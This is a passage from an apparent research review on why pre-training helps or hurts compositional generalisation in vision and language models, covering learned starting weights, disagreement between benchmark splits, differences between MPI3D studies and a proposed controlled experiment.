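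Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, trained all their networks from scratch when they compared architectures. They cited evidence that pre-training can make recombination worse, and they wanted full control over the training data.

Exposure could also favour pre-trained models on images, since large photograph collections contain many combinations of colour and shape. That would raise their scores, so it cannot explain why Camposampiero and colleagues found that they scored lower than models trained from scratch. At most, it could have contributed to the gain that Schott and colleagues found, but even this is doubtful because ImageNet is unlikely to contain many images like theirs of robot fingers holding small plastic shapes.

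### Starting weights as a source of bias

Fine-tuning and training from scratch start from different weights. Both the starting weights and the architecture affect a network's inductive bias. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias in Neural Networks* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared their effects by training 430 models. These were MLPs, convolutional models, LSTMs and transformers.

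Instead of pre-training on photographs, they used meta-learning to find good starting weights. The method takes a set of related tasks, each with a few training examples and some test examples. From the current starting weights θ, it makes one training step on a task:

θ′ = θ − α × (gradient of the training loss at θ)

Here α is a list of learning rates, one per weight. The method adjusts θ and α to lower the loss of the new weights θ′ on the test examples, and repeats this over many tasks. The trained network can then learn another task of the same kind in a single step.

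The three kinds of task were learning a rule about objects from a few examples, recognising handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets, and learning to compute remainders. In the remainder task, the network receives noisy remainders from dividing numbers by an unknown divisor and has to reproduce the function. The table compares random and learned starting weights on image inputs. Remainder scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

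| Task | Starting weights | MLP | Convolutional model | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object rules, 5 examples (accuracy, %) | random | 63.5 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| | learned | 82.3 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Characters (accuracy, %) | random | 28.5 | 73.6 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| | learned | 75.3 | 94.9 | 26.0 | 89.6 |
| Remainders, odd divisors first, then even (error) | random | 24.8 | 26.6 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
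| | learned | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Remainders, divisors 1–20 first, then 21–40 (error) | random | 31.1 | 29.2 | 49.0 | 39.7 |
| | learned | 53.9 | 55.0 | 92.2 | 84.4 |

On the object rules, learned weights reduced the gap between the best and worst architectures from 8 points to less than 4. With 15 examples, the gap fell from about 3 points to 1. The differences also nearly disappeared for remainders when the new divisors lay between those used in meta-learning.

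Character recognition is a partial exception. The transformer came close to the convolutional model, but the LSTM remained far behind, so the gap between best and worst did not shrink. Convolution's advantage also returned when meta-learning used fewer kinds of writing. With only ancient alphabets, the convolutional model fell from 94.9% to 89.8%, while the transformer fell from 89.6% to 55.4%.

The last two rows show a more serious failure. When meta-learning used divisors up to 20 and the test used larger ones, every architecture did worse starting from learned weights than from random ones. The table compares random networks after ten training steps with meta-learned networks after one, but the random networks were also better after a single step. Bencomo and colleagues plotted an LSTM's answers and found curves like those of the smaller divisors, even though the examples clearly pointed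 to a different function.

Learned starting weights can therefore help or hurt the same architecture. This supports the idea that ImageNet weights pull a network towards solutions that suit photographs and fit the training images, but fail on held-out combinations. However, the remainder test involves extrapolation, and none of the three tasks uses held-out combinations in the narrow sense. Meta-learning also selects weights for how well they adapt, whereas ImageNet training selects them for classifying photographs. It is therefore still an inference that ImageNet weights had this effect on MPI3D.

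### Differences between the tests

Changing only the test can also reverse the order of two models. Sun and colleagues ranked six approaches to language tasks on 18 splits of four datasets. The approaches were two kinds of LSTM, a Transformer, a specialised model for composition, and the pre-trained encoder-decoders BART and T5. Each split produced a ranking, and they measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ:

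τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average between pairs of splits was 0.22, which corresponds to the same order for about 61% of pairs of models if there are no ties. Random variation in training explains only some of this disagreement, since τ averaged 0.76 between runs of the same split with different seeds. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7.

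The table shows the percentage of correct outputs on some of the splits. Spider is a set of human-written questions, each with a matching database query. One of its splits makes the test combinations as different as possible from those in training (maximum divergence), and another tests longer outputs.

| Split | LSTM | Transformer | BART (pre-trained) | T5 (pre-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, jump | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 95.0 |
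| COGS | 21.3 | 56.1 | 78.6 | 82.9 |
| Spider, maximum divergence | 4.6 | 7.5 | 31.2 | 47.2 |
| Spider, length | 12.7 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 35.4 |

On Spider, BART scored 24 points above the from-scratch Transformer on one split and 10 points below it on the other. The order also reversed on MPI3D, but the Spider results come from a single study that used the same score for both splits. BART and T5 had nearly opposite results on the jump split, although both are pre-trained encoder-decoders. A study that included only one of them would reach a very different conclusion about pre-training depending on which one it chose.

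Test difficulty does not seem to explain the disagreements. Sun and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between the average score on two splits and how well their rankings agreed. Two tests could also define composition in the same way and still rank models differently. Rankings from splits that tested longer outputs on different datasets agreed with an average τ of only 0.16.

The two image studies also differ in what their splits leave out of training. The MPI3D composition split of Schott and colleagues uses only about 28% of the images for training, and none of these shows the arm in the middle of its range on both axes. Recognising an object in that position requires features that work in unfamiliar parts of the picture. ImageNet contains objects in many positions, so pre-training could well help.

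At c = 5, Camposampiero and colleagues reserve all values except the first for every factor. An image goes into the test set only if all six values are reserved, which leaves about 71% of the images for training:

1 − (5/6)² × (2/3)² × (39/40)² = 0.71

The training images include every position of the arm, so a from-scratch network can learn what objects look like everywhere, and features that work across positions offer less of an advantage. This difference would explain why pre-training helps on one split but not the other, and it fits the large gain that Schott and colleagues found for extrapolation. But their dSprites split also leaves most positions out of training, and pre-training lowered ResNet-101's score there. No experiment has tested the explanation, which might hold only for images that resemble photographs.

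The difference in scoring could reverse the order even if the networks behaved identically in the two studies. A pre-trained network that makes more mistakes than a from-scratch one, but smaller ones, can score higher on R² and lower on exact match. The training objectives differ in the same way, because regression penalises a prediction that is one step off only slightly, whereas classification gives no credit for a neighbouring value. Camposampiero and colleagues mention the change from regression to classification, the pre-processing and the choice of models as possible reasons for their much higher MPI3D scores, but say the exact origin is hard to identify. They do not discuss why the effect of pre-training changed direction.

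### An experiment to separate the causes

A controlled experiment could use DenseNet-121 on MPI3D, since both studies tested this network with weights from ImageNet-1k. It would vary one suspected cause at a time and keep everything else the same:

- *Starting weights:* random weights, ImageNet weights, ImageNet weights shuffled within each layer, and weights pre-trained on images of other objects with labels for colour, shape and position. The shuffled weights keep the range of values but destroy the learned features.
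- *Training time:* 50,000 and 500,000 steps for every kind of starting weights.
- *Training objective:* predicting numbers and choosing from a list.
- *Split:* the composition split of Schott and colleagues, and the c = 5 and c = 1 splits of Camposampiero and colleagues.

This makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 settings, or 240 runs with five random seeds per setting. Tuning the learning rate separately for each kind of starting weights would add runs, but the total could stay well below the 5,000 that Camposampiero and colleagues ran. A smaller second experiment could enlarge the images to 224 × 224 pixels and rescale their values as in ImageNet training.

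Researchers would choose settings and final versions using only familiar combinations, then compare networks on held-out combinations once their accuracy on familiar ones was equal. They could score every network with both R² and exact match. R² works for values chosen from a list because these also have a numerical error, and exact match works for predicted numbers if researchers round them to the nearest value on the list.

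If changing only the score reversed the ranking of the same networks, the disagreement would come from how the studies measure performance. If the ranking reversed between splits under both scores, the cause would be which combinations training leaves out. If pre-trained models fell behind only after 500,000 steps, that would suggest that training had overwritten their pre-trained features. If shuffled ImageNet weights did as badly as intact ones, the photographs would not be the cause, and the size of the starting weights would be a likelier explanation. If pre-training on labelled factors worked but pre-training on ImageNet did not, that would suggest that the result of Ito and colleagues extends from rules to images.
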